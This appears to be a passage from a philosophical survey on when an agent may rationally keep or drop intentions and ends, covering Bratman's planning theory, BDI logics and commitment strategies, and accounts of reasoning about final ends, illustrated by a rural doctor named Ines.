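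Mintoff (2004), in *Rule worship and the stability of intention*, offers another defence of sticking to a plan. If Ines knew when she decided that following through would be the worse option, she has already considered the matter adequately and can rationally refuse to reconsider it. This defence covers only the drawbacks she foresaw, so it would not justify ignoring a surprising letter.

Bratman suspected that designers of artificial agents could do without his restriction. They can build in whichever rule of reconsideration works best overall, and they never have to follow it themselves while seeing that it gives the wrong result. DeHelian and McClennen see no need for separate standards for humans and artificial agents, and neither does G. Smith. In *Strategies, scheduling effects, and the stability of intentions* (1992), Smith argues that human reasoning is also governed by some rules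 that reflection cannot override.

Smith also has a simpler explanation of why intentions are stable. Any system that takes time to think has to put off some questions while it works on others, so its intentions will persist as a by-product of the order in which it does things. Ines doesn't need a habit of loyalty to keep her from reconsidering her career while she is treating a child with pneumonia, because she is busy with the treatment.

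Scheduling explains well why Ines doesn't reconsider on a busy morning, but she also has free Sundays, and over several years she could easily find the time. The nurse who moved to the valley was relying on more than a full diary. The free Sundays are also a problem for Bratman's account. An afternoon's thought takes little effort compared with thirty years of work, so the effort of thinking can't justify leaving a whole career unexamined. The difficulty of moving house may well justify staying, but Ines would consider that anyway if she deliberated afresh. Bratman also worked out his account of habits for changes in belief, assuming that the agent's basic desires stay the same. It works well for deciding how Ines should respond to letters from the city, but it leaves open what she should do if she stops caring about the clinic.

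### Policies about what to give weight

Bratman's later work gives commitments a role within deliberation. In *Anchors for deliberation* (2007) he treats some of them as a form of valuing, and elsewhere he describes policies about how much weight to give a consideration when deciding what to do. In the earlier example, staying scored 8 and leaving scored 5. If Ines also counted the pleasures of the city in full, they would add 4 to leaving, which would then win by 9 to 8. But if she has a policy of giving those pleasures half weight when the clinic's survival is at stake, leaving scores 7 and she stays.

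Ines need not believe that concerts and restaurants are worth less than other people suppose. A colleague who shares her tastes and her beliefs about what is good could adopt a different policy and leave, and be just as rational. Bratman's anchors therefore differ from the judgments about what is best that a Platonist would use to guide deliberation. Ines can also revoke her policy, so it differs from the commitments that interested Frankfurt, which a person cannot bring herself to give up.

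But Bratman thinks she should be slow to reopen the policy and, if she does reopen it, slow to revise it. This presumption against revision goes further than his theory of habits, since it still applies on a free Sunday when she is thinking the whole matter through.

Within a single decision, a modeller can treat Ines's policy as an input and calculate as before. Over several years, however, she may adopt a different policy, which may change the weights. Bratman's account includes these changes, which a fixed-ends model leaves out, but it doesn't give a formula for which weights she should adopt.

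### Governing one's own life over time

If reconsidering a plan takes little effort, the presumption in favour of keeping it needs another justification. Bratman (2016), in *The Rational Dynamics of Planning Agency*, asks why sticking to a plan is not "a kind of bad faith", and concedes that the general benefits of planning do not fully explain why a person should stick to a plan in a particular case. He answers that planning is tied to self-governance, which is valuable in its own right.

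On Bratman's account, people govern themselves at a given time when a coherent practical standpoint guides what they do. Governing oneself over time takes more. *A Planning Agent's Self-Governance Over Time* (Bratman 2017) uses Jean-Paul Sartre's example of a young man who must choose between staying with his mother and joining the Free French, and who cannot rank the two. If he decides to stay and later decides to go, each choice expresses something he values, so he governs himself both times. But his life over the whole period lacks the connection it would have had if he had carried out his first decision.

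Bratman compares this connection to the one between people who act together. Two people who paint a house together each intend the painting to come about partly through the other's intention, and they fit their detailed plans together. Ines's intentions in spring and in September can be linked similarly. In spring she expects to act in September on the intention she is forming, and in September she fills in the plan she began in spring. Her spring intention can influence her September one but not the reverse, though influence also runs only forwards between the generations who build a cathedral.

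He then uses self-governance to explain willpower. Suppose you decide in the morning to have one drink at tonight's party, knowing that at the party you will think it better to drink more, and that you will regret it tomorrow if you do. Drinking more would break with your plan, but refusing seems to go against your judgment at the time, so neither seems to be self-governance. Bratman's solution is that you may also have the end of governing your life over time. At the party, that end is part of your standpoint and can shift it back towards the morning's decision, and your judgment may then change to match. This solution favours keeping to a plan only if your standpoint, including this end, would support doing so. Bratman also considers whether you would later regret following through, and uses this to avoid recommending that people drink the toxin in a well-known puzzle about resolute choice.

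If Ines still values both the clinic and the city in her third year and cannot rank them, the end of governing her own life favours staying, since otherwise she might switch back and forth for no new reason. If her devotion has gone, her other ends may outweigh that one. She can then leave and still be governing herself at that moment, although not across the three years. Even so, she may keep some continuity. Bratman notes that a student who switches from criminal law to tort law can still be carrying out her plan to earn a law degree, and Ines might likewise leave the clinic as part of a longer-standing plan to work wherever doctors are scarce.

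Critics have questioned how much self-governance can support. Bratman borrows from Frankfurt the claim that a person needs a place where she stands in order to govern herself, and he argues that people with inconsistent intentions lack one. Brunero raises two objections to this approach in *Ambivalence, Incoherence, and Self-Governance*. Bratman's claim is less obvious for small inconsistencies than for large ones. If Ines has promised to be in two places at the same time on Tuesday, she needs to sort out her diary, but it would be odd to conclude that she has no standpoint on her life.

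Hinchman (2017) asks why Ines's view in spring should have any bearing on what is rational for her in September, when she has to act. He finds Bratman's treatment of stability unsatisfactory and proposes that a person who commits herself expects to be "swept along" later by her part in a story about herself. Bratman allows that a life may have the unity of a story but thinks acting together with oneself is more basic.

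Millgram doubts that people need to be as unified as Bratman's theory suggests. He argues that human agency is segmented, and that this is a workable alternative to being either unified or fragmented. Philosophers have usually contrasted only unified and fragmented agents, which makes unity look compulsory. If Millgram is right, a doctor whose years in the valley and years in the city had little to do with each other might have done nothing wrong.

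Bratman's case against such a life assumes that the person already has the end of governing herself over time. He argues that this end is worth having and that it best explains how willpower can be self-governed. In *Planning, time, and self-governance*, he answers critics by denying that it lets people create reasons illegitimately. Someone without this end would still get the practical benefits of planning, but she would lack this further reason to stay at a clinic she no longer ranked above the alternative. A model of Ines built on his theory would therefore still take an end as given, though a more general one than the clinic's survival.

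## Logics and programs that state when an agent may drop a goal

According to Bratman's theory, Ines should not reconsider her plan unless something makes it worth reconsidering. She can follow this rule because she already has a sense of which changes are serious. A programmer who wants a machine to follow it has to write the condition down. From the late 1980s, computer scientists turned the theory into formal logics for stating when an agent may drop a goal and proving what follows. This approach is called BDI, for belief, desire and intention.

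### Beliefs and goals as sets of worlds

BDI logics describe a state of mind with possible worlds, which are complete ways things might be. Ines believes a sentence if it is true in every world compatible with her beliefs. If the clinic gets its grant in some of those worlds but not in others, she has no belief about whether it will. Likewise, a sentence is one of her goals if it is true in every world she aims for. BEL(p) and GOAL(p) stand for these two attitudes. Some of the logics add INTEND(p), with a further set of worlds for what she has committed herself to doing.

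Rao and Georgeff (1991), in *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture*, model each world as a tree with one past and many possible futures. If Ines doesn't know whether the grant has been approved, she considers at least two trees possible, and each has a branch on which she stays and a branch on which she leaves. The different trees represent her uncertainty, and the branches within each tree represent her choices. A sentence is "inevitable" if it is true along every branch from the present and "optional" if it is true along at least one. The formula ◇p means that p is true sooner or later, and □p means that p is true from now on.

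Rao and Georgeff define a goal more narrowly than a desire. An agent's desires can conflict, but her goals must be consistent, and she must believe that she can achieve them. Their goal operator applies both to final ends, which she wants for their own sake, and to means.

Cohen and Levesque's *Intention is choice with commitment* (1990), which set the pattern for later work, required every world that an agent aims for to be one that she thinks possible. This makes everything she believes one of her goals, because a sentence that is true in all the worlds she thinks possible is true in any selection from them. Someone who wants a tooth filled and is sure that it will hurt therefore has the pain as a goal too. In Rao and Georgeff's version, where each world is a tree of possible futures, every tree that the agent thinks possible must contain a pruned tree that she aims for, but she may also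 aim for trees that correspond to none she thinks possible. If the filling doesn't hurt in one of those trees, the pain isn't a goal, because a goal must be true in every tree she aims for.

### Persistent goals

Cohen and Levesque did not treat intention as a basic attitude. They built it out of belief and goal, using the notion of a persistent goal. Creel, Menzel and Ioerger (2007), in *Intention Is Commitment with Expectation*, set out the definition, which amounts to this for an agent x:

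P-GOAL(x, p) ≡ GOAL(x, LATER p) ∧ BEL(x, ¬p) ∧ BEFORE( BEL(x, p) ∨ BEL(x, □¬p), ¬GOAL(x, LATER p) )

LATER p means that p is false now but will be true at some point. BEFORE(a, b) means that if b ever comes true, a comes true first. So agent x has the goal that p come true later, believes that p isn't true yet, and will not give up the goal until she believes either that p is true or that it never will be.

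For Ines, let p be "the clinic has been open for five years since I arrived". It can't be "the clinic is open", because that is already true and a persistent goal must be something the agent believes is not yet true. The definition suits projects that can be finished, but devotion to a person or a cause has no completion date, so a modeller has to invent one.

Losing interest is not one of the grounds for dropping the goal. If Ines stops caring in year three while the clinic is flourishing, she violates the last clause. That clause is part of the definition of a persistent goal and refers to the future, so, strictly, she never had one. Yet her state of mind in year one might have been the same as that of a colleague who stayed for good and did have a persistent goal. Rao and Georgeff avoid this by treating intention as basic and describing its persistence in a separate axiom, so whether Ines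 has an intention today doesn't depend on what she does in two years.

Cohen and Levesque call the agent in the definition fanatical, and they also define a more flexible agent, whose goal is relative to a further sentence q, typically her reason for having the goal. This gives her a third ground for dropping it, BEL(x, ¬q), the belief that q is false. If q is "the valley has no other hospital within an hour", Ines may drop the clinic when the new road puts the city hospital twenty minutes away, even though the clinic could still survive. Their *Persistence, Intention, and Commitment* (1990) allows q to concern another of the agent's goals or somebody else's intentions. For example, Ines might be committed to the clinic for as long as she believes that the nurse means to stay.

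A team needs more than matching goals of this kind. If Ines privately learned that the clinic was doomed, she could drop her goal and leave the nurse working for nothing. Levesque, Cohen and Nunes (1990), in *On Acting Together*, argue that team members must care about the state of the joint effort. Under their definition of joint commitment, a member who finds out that the goal is achieved or hopeless gains the goal of telling the others.

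Making one goal relative to another raises the same problem for the second goal. Suppose Ines's goal of the clinic is relative to her goal of good health in the valley, which is in turn relative to a wish to be useful. The chain has to stop somewhere. If the top goal is persistent and relative to nothing, she is a fanatic about it, because she can drop it only when she finds it achieved or impossible. If it is an ordinary goal, she may drop it at any time, and the theory doesn't specify when she should. A modeller could also let q be "I still care about the clinic", but Ines could then drop the goal for any reason, and the model wouldn't explain why she did.

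Cohen and Levesque define an intention to act as a persistent goal of having done the action right after believing that one was about to do it. The belief condition excludes accidents. If Ines intends to ring the emergency bell but rings it by accident when her sleeve brushes against it, she has not carried out her intention.

Munindar Singh found faults in the theory, which Creel and colleagues set out to repair. He objected that an agent cannot intentionally do the same kind of thing twice in a row, because a persistent goal must be for something not yet true, and an agent who has just given an injection cannot have the goal of having just given one. If Ines had just vaccinated one twin, she could not intentionally vaccinate the other. Creel and colleagues reply that people intend an action together with an outcome they expect from it, so Ines gives one injection to protect the first child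 and another to protect the second. Singh also objected that, on certain assumptions, an agent's persistent goals were guaranteed to come about whether or not she did anything. Creel and colleagues add an axiom against endless procrastination, which requires a committed agent to adopt, at some point, a plan she believes will work.

### Three ways of being committed

Because Rao and Georgeff put persistence in an axiom of its own, a designer can exchange one policy for another without redefining intention. Their three policies all have the form

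INTEND(inevitable ◇p) → inevitable( INTEND(inevitable ◇p) U D )

where U means "until" and D is the condition for dropping the intention. If D never comes about, the agent keeps the intention for ever, unless another axiom forbids it.

| Strategy | Dropping condition D | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Blind | BEL(p) | She believes she has succeeded |
| Single-minded | BEL(p) ∨ ¬BEL(optional ◇p) | She believes she has succeeded, or no longer believes that she can |
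| Open-minded | BEL(p) ∨ ¬GOAL(optional ◇p) | She believes she has succeeded, or success is no longer among her goals |

Suppose that in Ines's third year the health authority sends her a letter saying that the clinic will close for good in the spring. If she is blindly committed, she must keep intending that it reach its fifth year, because she doesn't believe that it has. But Rao and Georgeff's other axioms allow an agent to intend only what she believes she can achieve. Ines can therefore obey all the axioms only by disbelieving the letter.

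A further axiom of the logic says that nobody keeps an intention forever. A blindly committed agent gives up an intention only when she believes she has succeeded, so Ines must eventually believe the clinic reached its fifth year. If her beliefs are also always true, then it did reach it. The axioms therefore imply that no clinic run by such a doctor ever closes early, so they cannot describe what she would do if one did. A program that followed the blind rule and ignored the other axioms would keep ordering bandages after the clinic had closed.

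A single-minded Ines reads the letter, stops believing that the clinic can last five years and drops her intention. The axiom alone only permits her to drop it, but she must, because she can't intend what she believes is out of reach. Rao and Georgeff regard Cohen and Levesque's fanatic as a single-minded agent whose beliefs are true. But the two conditions for dropping an intention differ when an agent is unsure. Suppose Ines instead hears a rumour that the authority has irrevocably decided to close the clinic, and she thinks it may be true. In some of the trees she has in mind, no branch leads to a fifth year, so she no longer believes that success is possible, and Rao and Georgeff's rule releases her. Cohen and Levesque's rule does not, because she doesn't believe that success is impossible either.

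Neither rule depends on how likely the rumour is. If the clinic's chance of surviving with Ines there fell from 0.8 to 0.05, an expected-utility calculation would reflect the change, but these logics would still classify its survival as possible.

An open-minded Ines also drops her intention when the letter comes, because she too must believe her goals are achievable. The two differ only if no letter comes. If the clinic is thriving and she has stopped wanting it to survive, the open-minded Ines may leave, whereas the single-minded Ines has to stay until the fifth anniversary. This open-minded agent can lose an end without new information about the world, but the axiom specifies only what happens to her intention once the goal is gone, and the logic doesn't explain why she lost the goal.

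Rao and Georgeff also suggest a mixed strategy, which they find particularly interesting, where an agent is open-minded about ends and single-minded about means. She can change her ends, but once she has settled on a means she will not reconsider it. This may suit a short errand, but it looks worse over a career. Ines could give up on rural medicine and still feel bound to finish the training course she chose to prepare for it.

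### How often to check

A dropping condition leaves open how often an agent should check whether the condition holds. Checking takes time, and Kinny and Georgeff's 1991 simulations measured how much this hurts an agent's performance. They used a simplified version of the Tileworld test bed, a grid on which the agent plans a route to a hole that may vanish, then walks there one square at a time. They called an agent bold if it finished its plan before thinking again, and cautious if it reconsidered at every step.

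Kinny and Georgeff measured an agent's effectiveness by the share of available points it collected. They varied how fast the grid changed and how long planning took. Shorter planning times favoured the cautious agents, which plan more.

A calculation with invented figures shows why both factors matter. Let every hole be eight squares away and every step take one tick of the clock. If making a plan takes a quarter of a tick, a bold agent needs 8.25 ticks for a journey and a cautious agent, which plans before each step, needs 10. Now suppose that some holes close just after the agent has taken its second step. The cautious agent has used 2.5 ticks and turns to another hole, but the bold agent walks all the way to a square where there is nothing to fill and uses 8.25. If f is the fraction of holes that close in this way, the bold agent is quicker on average when

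1.75 × (1 − f) > 5.75 × f

which means when f is below about 0.23. If a plan takes a whole tick, a completed journey costs the bold agent 9 ticks and the cautious agent 16, and an abandoned one costs them 9 and 4. The bold agent is then quicker until f reaches about 0.58. With slow planning, more than half the holes have to vanish before constant reconsideration is worth its price.

An agent that could check whether its hole was still open without spending any time on it would beat both. It would plan once and stop walking as soon as the hole closed, which is roughly single-minded commitment. The bold agent is closer to blind commitment, but only until it reaches the hole.

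The results don't apply to changes in what an agent wants, because every agent in the experiment wanted points throughout. The experimenters needed this constant goal to compare the agents.

### Beliefs and intentions in one database

The logics of the 1990s cover how long an intention lasts much more fully than how a new intention fits with existing ones. Van Zee, Doder and colleagues (2020), in *Intention as Commitment toward Time*, illustrate the problem with a household robot called Bobby. Its first version drops its current task at each new request, so it never delivers the beer people ask for. After an update, it leaves every task until just before the deadline, and it reaches the shop after closing because an open bridge delayed it. The next version keeps a timetable but can't rearrange it, so when Bobby has to clean the house at noon, it misses its two o'clock shopping slot and never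 cooks dinner.

Yoav Shoham proposed in 2009 that designers treat this as a problem of managing databases. A planner, whose workings the theory does not specify, sends entries to a database of beliefs and a database of intentions. An intention is a pair (a, t), meaning that the agent will do action a at time t. Shoham later built a calendar application on these ideas.

Shoham's rules treat the conditions for an action differently from its effects. If Ines intends to hold a vaccination day in May, she must believe that the children who attend will be vaccinated. She doesn't have to believe that the vaccine will arrive, but she must not believe that it won't. Van Zee and colleagues call such conditions assumptions, and they note that this requirement is weaker than Bratman's, which would also require her to settle in time how to get the vaccine.

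Beliefs that rest on intentions need separate treatment. In an old puzzle, a hero finds Little Nell tied to a railway track. He plans to rescue her, infers that she will be safe, concludes that nothing needs doing and drops the plan. Van Zee and colleagues distinguish strong beliefs, which don't depend on the agent's plans, from weak beliefs, which follow once the intentions are added. The hero's belief that Nell will be safe is weak. It disappears if he drops the plan, so it can't be a reason for dropping the plan.

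The two databases cohere if the agent's beliefs leave it possible to carry out all the intentions together. Thomas Icard, Eric Pacuit and Shoham required a possible course of events on which the precondition of every intended action holds. Van Zee and Doder (2016), in *AGM-Style Revision of Beliefs and Intentions from a Database Perspective (Preliminary Version)*, showed that this condition is too weak. Suppose Ines has $40,000 and intends to buy a scanner for $30,000 in June and mend the roof for $25,000 in September. On a course of events where she buys nothing, she can afford the scanner in June and the roof in September. Both preconditions hold, so her intentions pass the test even though she can't afford to carry out both.

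Van Zee and Doder therefore gave sequences of actions preconditions of their own. With July and August free, Ines's intentions cohere if

it is possible that pre(scanner, x, y, roof) holds in June, for some actions x and y

This fails unless x or y brings in $15,000. The exception matters because the logic doesn't restrict how she gets the money. Van Zee and colleagues point out that Bobby's plans might cohere only if it robs a bank between two purchases. The database may then imply that Bobby will rob one, even if it wants to avoid doing so.

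The databases have to change when the agent learns something new or adopts a new intention. For beliefs, van Zee and colleagues start from the AGM postulates, which Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson proposed in 1985. Roughly, the agent must accept the new information, end up with consistent beliefs if the information is itself consistent, and simply add it to her old beliefs when nothing conflicts. For intentions, the databases must be coherent after the revision, and the agent must make room for a new intention by any means short of changing a belief. For example, Ines may cancel the roof to make room for the scanner, but she may not make room by changing her belief about what the roof costs.

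Their main result is a representation theorem, comparable in kind to von Neumann and Morgenstern's. Any way of revising that satisfies the postulates works as if the agent had two things. One is a ranking of the possible courses of events by plausibility, and her new beliefs are whatever is true in

the most plausible courses of events in which the new information is true

A selection function picks the intentions to keep so that the databases cohere again. The theorem covers revision up to a chosen date, so a single formula can represent all the courses of events the agent has in mind. Van Zee and colleagues extend the approach to a series of revisions.

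If Ines's grant was large enough for both projects but is then cut to $40,000, the theorem guarantees that a ranking and a selection function can describe her revision. It doesn't determine whether she should give up the scanner or the roof. A doctor could satisfy the postulates whether she always sacrificed the equipment or always sacrificed the building. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem similarly left Ines's ranking of outcomes open.

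### Keeping the best intentions

*GROVE*, Leask's doctoral thesis on intention revision, takes up a definition by Grant and colleagues that requires a rational agent's intentions to be optimal as well as consistent with one another and with its beliefs. Leask's example is a rover collecting rocks on Mars. The rover should abandon a rock that turns out to be the tip of a buried boulder. If its wheels slip and a rock falls into the collection bin by accident, it should cross that rock off its list, since the goal has been achieved. If another rock falls on the ground, the rover should pick it up and try again, because the goal may still be achievable even though one plan failed.

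So far a single-minded agent would do the same. It would act differently if the rover noticed a more interesting rock and had no room for it. Leask holds that the rover should give up one of the old rocks if that leads to a better result overall, even if it has already made progress towards the old rock and could still collect it. Single-minded commitment forbids this. By Leask's standard, Ines could give up a clinic that could survive for a good enough post in the city. This brings back much of the comparing of options that Bratman introduced intentions to avoid.

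GROVE, the model that gives the thesis its name, works out the possible ways of carrying out each goal and combines them into schedules that interleave steps towards different goals. It then removes the schedules that can't be executed and picks the one the agent most prefers. The number of schedules grows quickly. Two plans of three steps each can be interleaved in 20 ways, and three plans of five steps each in 756,756. Leask therefore adds a version that examines only a sample. If one schedule in twenty is good enough, a random sample of 60 has about a 95% chance of including at least one of them.

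The model needs the agent's preferences before it can start, because they order the schedules. But Leask allows for changes in what an agent desires. Wanting the newly noticed rock is a new desire, and losing a desire is a good reason to drop the intention that served it. In both cases, the agent begins revising its intentions after the desire has changed.

### The desires behind the intentions

Most of this work makes the same division between the rules for dropping intentions and the agent's top-level desires, which come from elsewhere. An agent can drop an intention because it has succeeded, because success is impossible, because the reason for the intention has gone, or because the intention no longer fits with its others. Each rule is exact enough for a program to follow. In the database view, the top-level desires are inside the planner, and in Tileworld they are the scores.

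These logics still allow an agent's top-level desires to change over time. Rao and Georgeff's axioms, for example, would permit an open-minded agent to have different goals tomorrow. They say that their paper deals only with how agents maintain intentions and leaves how agents form them through deliberation for other work. When Shapiro, Lespérance and Levesque (2005) proposed a method for handling changes in goals in *Goal Change*, they observed that such changes had long received less attention than changes in belief.

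*A Dynamic Preference Logic for reasoning about Agent Programming* (Souza, Vieira and colleagues, 2019) goes further than most by giving its agent two orderings of possible worlds, one by plausibility and one by desirability, and letting the same operations rearrange either. One operation takes a sentence and moves every world in which it is true above every world in which it is false, otherwise leaving the order unchanged. Applied to Ines's desires with the sentence "I live in the city", it would place every world in which she lives there above every world in which she doesn't, whatever happens to the clinic. The logic determines her new ordering exactly, but somebody outside it has to supply the sentence and decide when to apply the operation.

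## The case that ends themselves can be reasoned about

BDI logics take an agent's top-level desires as given. Many philosophers think we can reason about these desires too, and they usually start with a remark in which Aristotle seems to deny it. In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, he wrote that we deliberate about means, not ends. A doctor does not deliberate about whether to heal, he said, nor an orator about whether to convince.

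### What Aristotle's remark rules out

The Greek phrase translated as "means" literally refers to things "toward" the end. Wiggins (1980), in *Deliberation and Practical Reason*, takes it to cover constitutive means as well as causal ones, such as a drug that relieves pain. When we deliberate about constitutive means, we ask what an end consists in. Ines may not ask whether to care about a patient's health, but she can ask whether health, for a ninety-year-old man, means living longer or spending fewer months in hospital.

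Cammack (2013), in *Aristotle's Denial of Deliberation about Ends*, thinks this popular reading gets Aristotle wrong. If deciding what counts as the end is itself one of the things toward the end, then "deliberating about the end" has no separate meaning. She also points out that when Aristotle investigates happiness, he uses verbs such as "examine" and "define", never "deliberate". On her reading, deliberation is choosing between actions in our power. Our ultimate ends come from nature, so we do not choose them, but we can still think about them rationally. Her account leaves less to individual choice than Wiggins's does, but it does not support Hume, because it still allows reasoning about ends without calling it deliberation.

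Kolnai (1962), in *Deliberation is of Ends*, rejected Aristotle's claim that we deliberate only about means. People have many goals, some of which conflict, and someone with a little money to spare may have to decide between a holiday and an encyclopaedia. On his account, she is choosing between ends rather than between means to the same end. But the thesis is milder than its title suggests. As Cammack notes, Kolnai's "ends" serve wider "themes" or "interests", so a defender of Aristotle could call them means.

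John Dewey objected to the idea that people first have an end and then look for means to it. He thought that people form their ends while dealing with a problem, and that learning about the means changes what they aim at. One of his illustrations was Charles Lamb's comic tale of villagers who discover roast pork when a house burns down with the pigs inside, and who keep burning down houses to get more. Dewey argued that nobody can judge whether roast pork is worth having without considering what it takes to get it. An instrumentalist could reply that the villagers wanted both pork and houses all along and merely misjudged how much they had to give up for the pork. Dewey also had a political motive. In *Practical Reasoning About Final Ends*, a review of Henry Richardson's book of the same title, Garver writes that Dewey thought belief in ultimate ends encouraged fanaticism. Even if that makes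 the belief dangerous, it could still be true.

### Making an end more specific

Richardson (1994) gave the most detailed account of how an agent might reason about ends. Its central idea is specification, which means revising an end by making it more definite. Roughly, one end specifies another if anyone who achieves the first thereby achieves the second, and the first adds relevant detail about what to do, for whom, where or how.

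Suppose Ines describes her end as serving the district. The health authority offers her money for either a night emergency service or a daytime practice for people with long-term illnesses. Both would serve the district, so her end doesn't determine which she should choose. She can't choose the more effective means either, because she hasn't decided what counts as serving the district well.

She begins by thinking of more definite versions of the end:

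- to treat everyone in the district who falls ill
- to make sure that people in the district who cannot travel get medical care
- to become the best-known doctor in the district

Ines can rule out the last of these at once, since a doctor can be famous without serving anybody. The other two are genuine specifications, and she compares them by asking how well each fits with the rest of what she cares about. Treating everyone would mean working nights as well as days. She also wants to practise carefully and to spend time with her sister, who lives in the valley, and she could do neither if she were always exhausted. Caring for people who cannot travel fits with both of these ends and with her firm conviction that she must not abandon an old farmer who no longer drives.

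The adjustment can go the other way. If Ines found that even the narrower end left no time for her sister, she might decide that seeing her sister means one good day a month and not supper every evening. She might also find that the narrower end had an implication she could not accept, such as ignoring a child with a broken arm whose parents own a car, and amend it again. She ends up with a final end that she did not have in this form before, and it favours the daytime practice. It also settles a question that the vague version left open. A new road that put the city hospital twenty minutes away would not release her, because the farmer still couldn't drive there.

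Richardson's standard is the coherence of the whole set of ends. An objection associated with the nineteenth-century philosopher Henry Sidgwick is that such comparisons are rational only if some common measure, such as total happiness, underlies them. Garver reports Richardson's reply that Sidgwick confused a principle's generality with its authority. Some of our firmest judgments are about particular cases. Ines may be surer that she must not abandon the farmer than she is of any theory of happiness, and she can reasonably revise the theory to fit that judgment.

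Specification does not cover every case. Garver describes someone who starts out wanting to be a doctor, learns more about what doctors do, and finds law school increasingly attractive. This person drops an end rather than refining it. Coherence also allows more than one outcome. A different doctor could start with the same vague end, care more about emergencies than about long-term illness, and choose the night service with an equally coherent set of ends.

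### Choosing a final end

A person can specify an end only if they already have one. Schmidtz asks how someone could rationally acquire a final end, and answers by describing ends that a person achieves by coming to have other ends. In his example, a teenager named Kate badly wants a career but has no idea what to do with her life. When she decides to become a surgeon, she achieves the end of settling on a career. Schmidtz calls such ends "maieutic", after the midwifery to which Socrates compared his teaching.

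Schmidtz argues that surgery can be a final end for Kate even though she chose it in order to have a career, because the reason for choosing an end can differ from the reason for pursuing it. A young academic might cultivate a love of writing because academics who love to write tend to do well. If the plan works, he will love writing and may keep doing it after he retires, when it can no longer help his career. The two reasons also differ in what would undermine them. If Kate practised surgery only for prestige, she would lose her reason to continue when she stopped wanting prestige. But she has already achieved her teenage end of settling on a career, so she can no longer have that end and still be devoted to surgery.

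Kate would achieve her teenage end by settling on any career, so she needs a way to compare careers. Schmidtz suggests asking how much each would give her to live for. She loves playing jazz guitar, but she wants to be good at what she does, and her friends find her playing intolerable. An end should also be difficult enough to absorb her without overwhelming her. A person's own satisfaction does not settle the question, since a chess champion may find chess supremely important partly because he is losing the capacity to care about anything else. If these considerations don't decide between careers, Kate may reasonably pick one and hope to grow into it, just as a buyer who cannot rank two cars eventually has to pick one.

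Schmidtz's argument intentionally uses only ordinary reasoning about means. He claims that final ends can be rational as choices, not that they are rational in themselves. An instrumentalist could accept most of this, since Fehige already allows that people may have reason to cultivate a desire. The argument explains how Ines might have come to the clinic better than why she might leave. On Schmidtz's account, the end of settling on a career returns only after someone has rejected her current one. In her third year, Ines could still ask whether something else would give her more to live for than the clinic does, but if she judged by how much the clinic grips her, her answer would partly depend on the devotion in question.

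### Ends without an exact finishing line

In *Precis of rational powers in action* (2023), Sergio Tenenbaum argues that nearly everything people pursue takes time and leaves partly open what would count as success. Someone writing a book has not fixed in advance how long or how good it must be, or when it must be finished. Decision theory starts from preferences at a moment, whereas his theory starts from actions in progress. When someone is making a cake, for example, making the cake is the end and making the batter is a means to it.

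In Tenenbaum's main example, a cook stops between whipping the eggs and measuring the flour to listen to the radio. At each instant she would rather listen for one more millisecond, which makes no difference to the cake, but if she always acts on that preference, there will be no cake. Ines faces the same problem over years. She could close the practice an hour early on any given afternoon and still be serving the district, but not if she did so every afternoon, and no single afternoon marks the boundary. Tenenbaum concludes that someone with such an end may pass up what she most prefers at a given moment, and must sometimes do so. Ines could therefore be irrational over three years without having been irrational on any one day.

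In the blog post *Rational Powers in Action III*, Tenenbaum uses Warren Quinn's puzzle of the self-torturer to answer decision theorists who might insist that there must be a best stopping point. A woman wears a device that gives electric shocks, and she receives $100,000 each time she turns it up by one setting. She can barely feel the difference between neighbouring settings, but the highest ones are agony, and she would give back all the money to escape them. Decision theory requires a last setting at which she may stop. Suppose a man's bad back already hurts as much as that setting, and someone offers him $100,000, once only, for an increase in pain that he cannot detect. Calling him irrational for accepting seems absurd, but Tenenbaum argues that decision theory must do so if it forbids the woman the same step. Tenenbaum's own theory can treat them differently, because only the woman's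 step belongs to a series that threatens her end of living without much pain.

Brunero, in *The Extended Theory of Instrumental Rationality and Means-Ends Coherence*, argues that a theory built on actions in progress can't account for incoherence that arises before the agent acts. Suppose a man decides to swim in a race tomorrow and knows that he must intend to register now, but has no intention of registering. He is already incoherent, though he has done nothing yet toward swimming. Tenenbaum can reply that actions have gaps, like the cook's time at the radio, and that the man's action begins with a gap when he forms the intention to swim. Brunero objects that if the man never takes a step, there are no steps for the gap to lie between, just as there is no hole once someone has eaten the doughnut. The objection seems right, and it matters for commitments, because Ines had committed herself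 to the clinic months before she did anything about it. Brunero also disputes Tenenbaum's claim that it is always irrational to knowingly fail to pursue sufficient means to an end one is pursuing.

Andreou (2023), in *Instrumental rationality and proceeding acceptably over time*, is more sympathetic but questions three of his conclusions. She doubts that someone can be irrational over a period without being irrational at any moment in it. What a person is doing at a given moment can go beyond what she completes in that moment. A would-be author who looks at one more web page has completed something harmless, but she may also, at that moment, be frittering away her life. Likewise, Ines might be letting the practice slide on a particular Tuesday, even though closing early that day does no damage.

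Andreou also thinks that Tenenbaum sets the standard of success too low by letting an agent settle for a "good enough" result. If the self-torturer would find setting 0 satisfactory and setting 20 great, it is hard to see why she may stop at 0. Andreou proposes that even when, for every option, there is another the agent prefers, the agent should at least choose one from the best category available. For the same reason, Andreou objects to Tenenbaum's tolerance of wavering. In one of Tenenbaum's examples, Larry spends $200 on equipment for a football career, then decides ten minutes later to be a stay-at-home father, which requires a $200 DVD. Tenenbaum sees no irrationality unless repeated changes leave Larry's finances in an unacceptable state. Andreou replies that something has already gone wrong if the changes take Larry from a good financial position to a merely satisfactory one.

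Tenenbaum's argument is about how a model describes an end. The earlier calculation for Ines gave 10 to an open clinic in five years and 0 to a closed one. But serving the district has no such date, and she has to judge as she goes along whether a given year's work was enough. Tenenbaum does not claim that reason can criticize a person's basic ends. He says it may be foolish to build a monument to a minor philosopher in one's garden, but that this is not a matter for a theory of instrumental rationality.

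### A network in which goals compete

"Fit" has so far been a matter of judgment. Millgram and Thagard (1996), in *Deliberative coherence*, argued that a theory of coherent plans should be one that a computer can run. In Thagard and Millgram (1997), in *Inference to the best plan*, the theory has six principles, which apply to "factors", meaning actions and goals alike:

- Symmetry: if one factor coheres with another, the second coheres with the first.
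- Facilitation: actions that together help to achieve a goal cohere with it and with each other, but less so the more actions the goal requires.
- Incompatibility: factors that exclude each other are strongly incoherent, and factors that are hard to combine are weakly incoherent.
- Goal priority: some goals are desirable for reasons other than coherence, such as biological need or upbringing.
- Judgment: what helps or hinders what can depend on the agent's factual beliefs.
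- Decision: the agent decides by assessing the coherence of actions and goals together.

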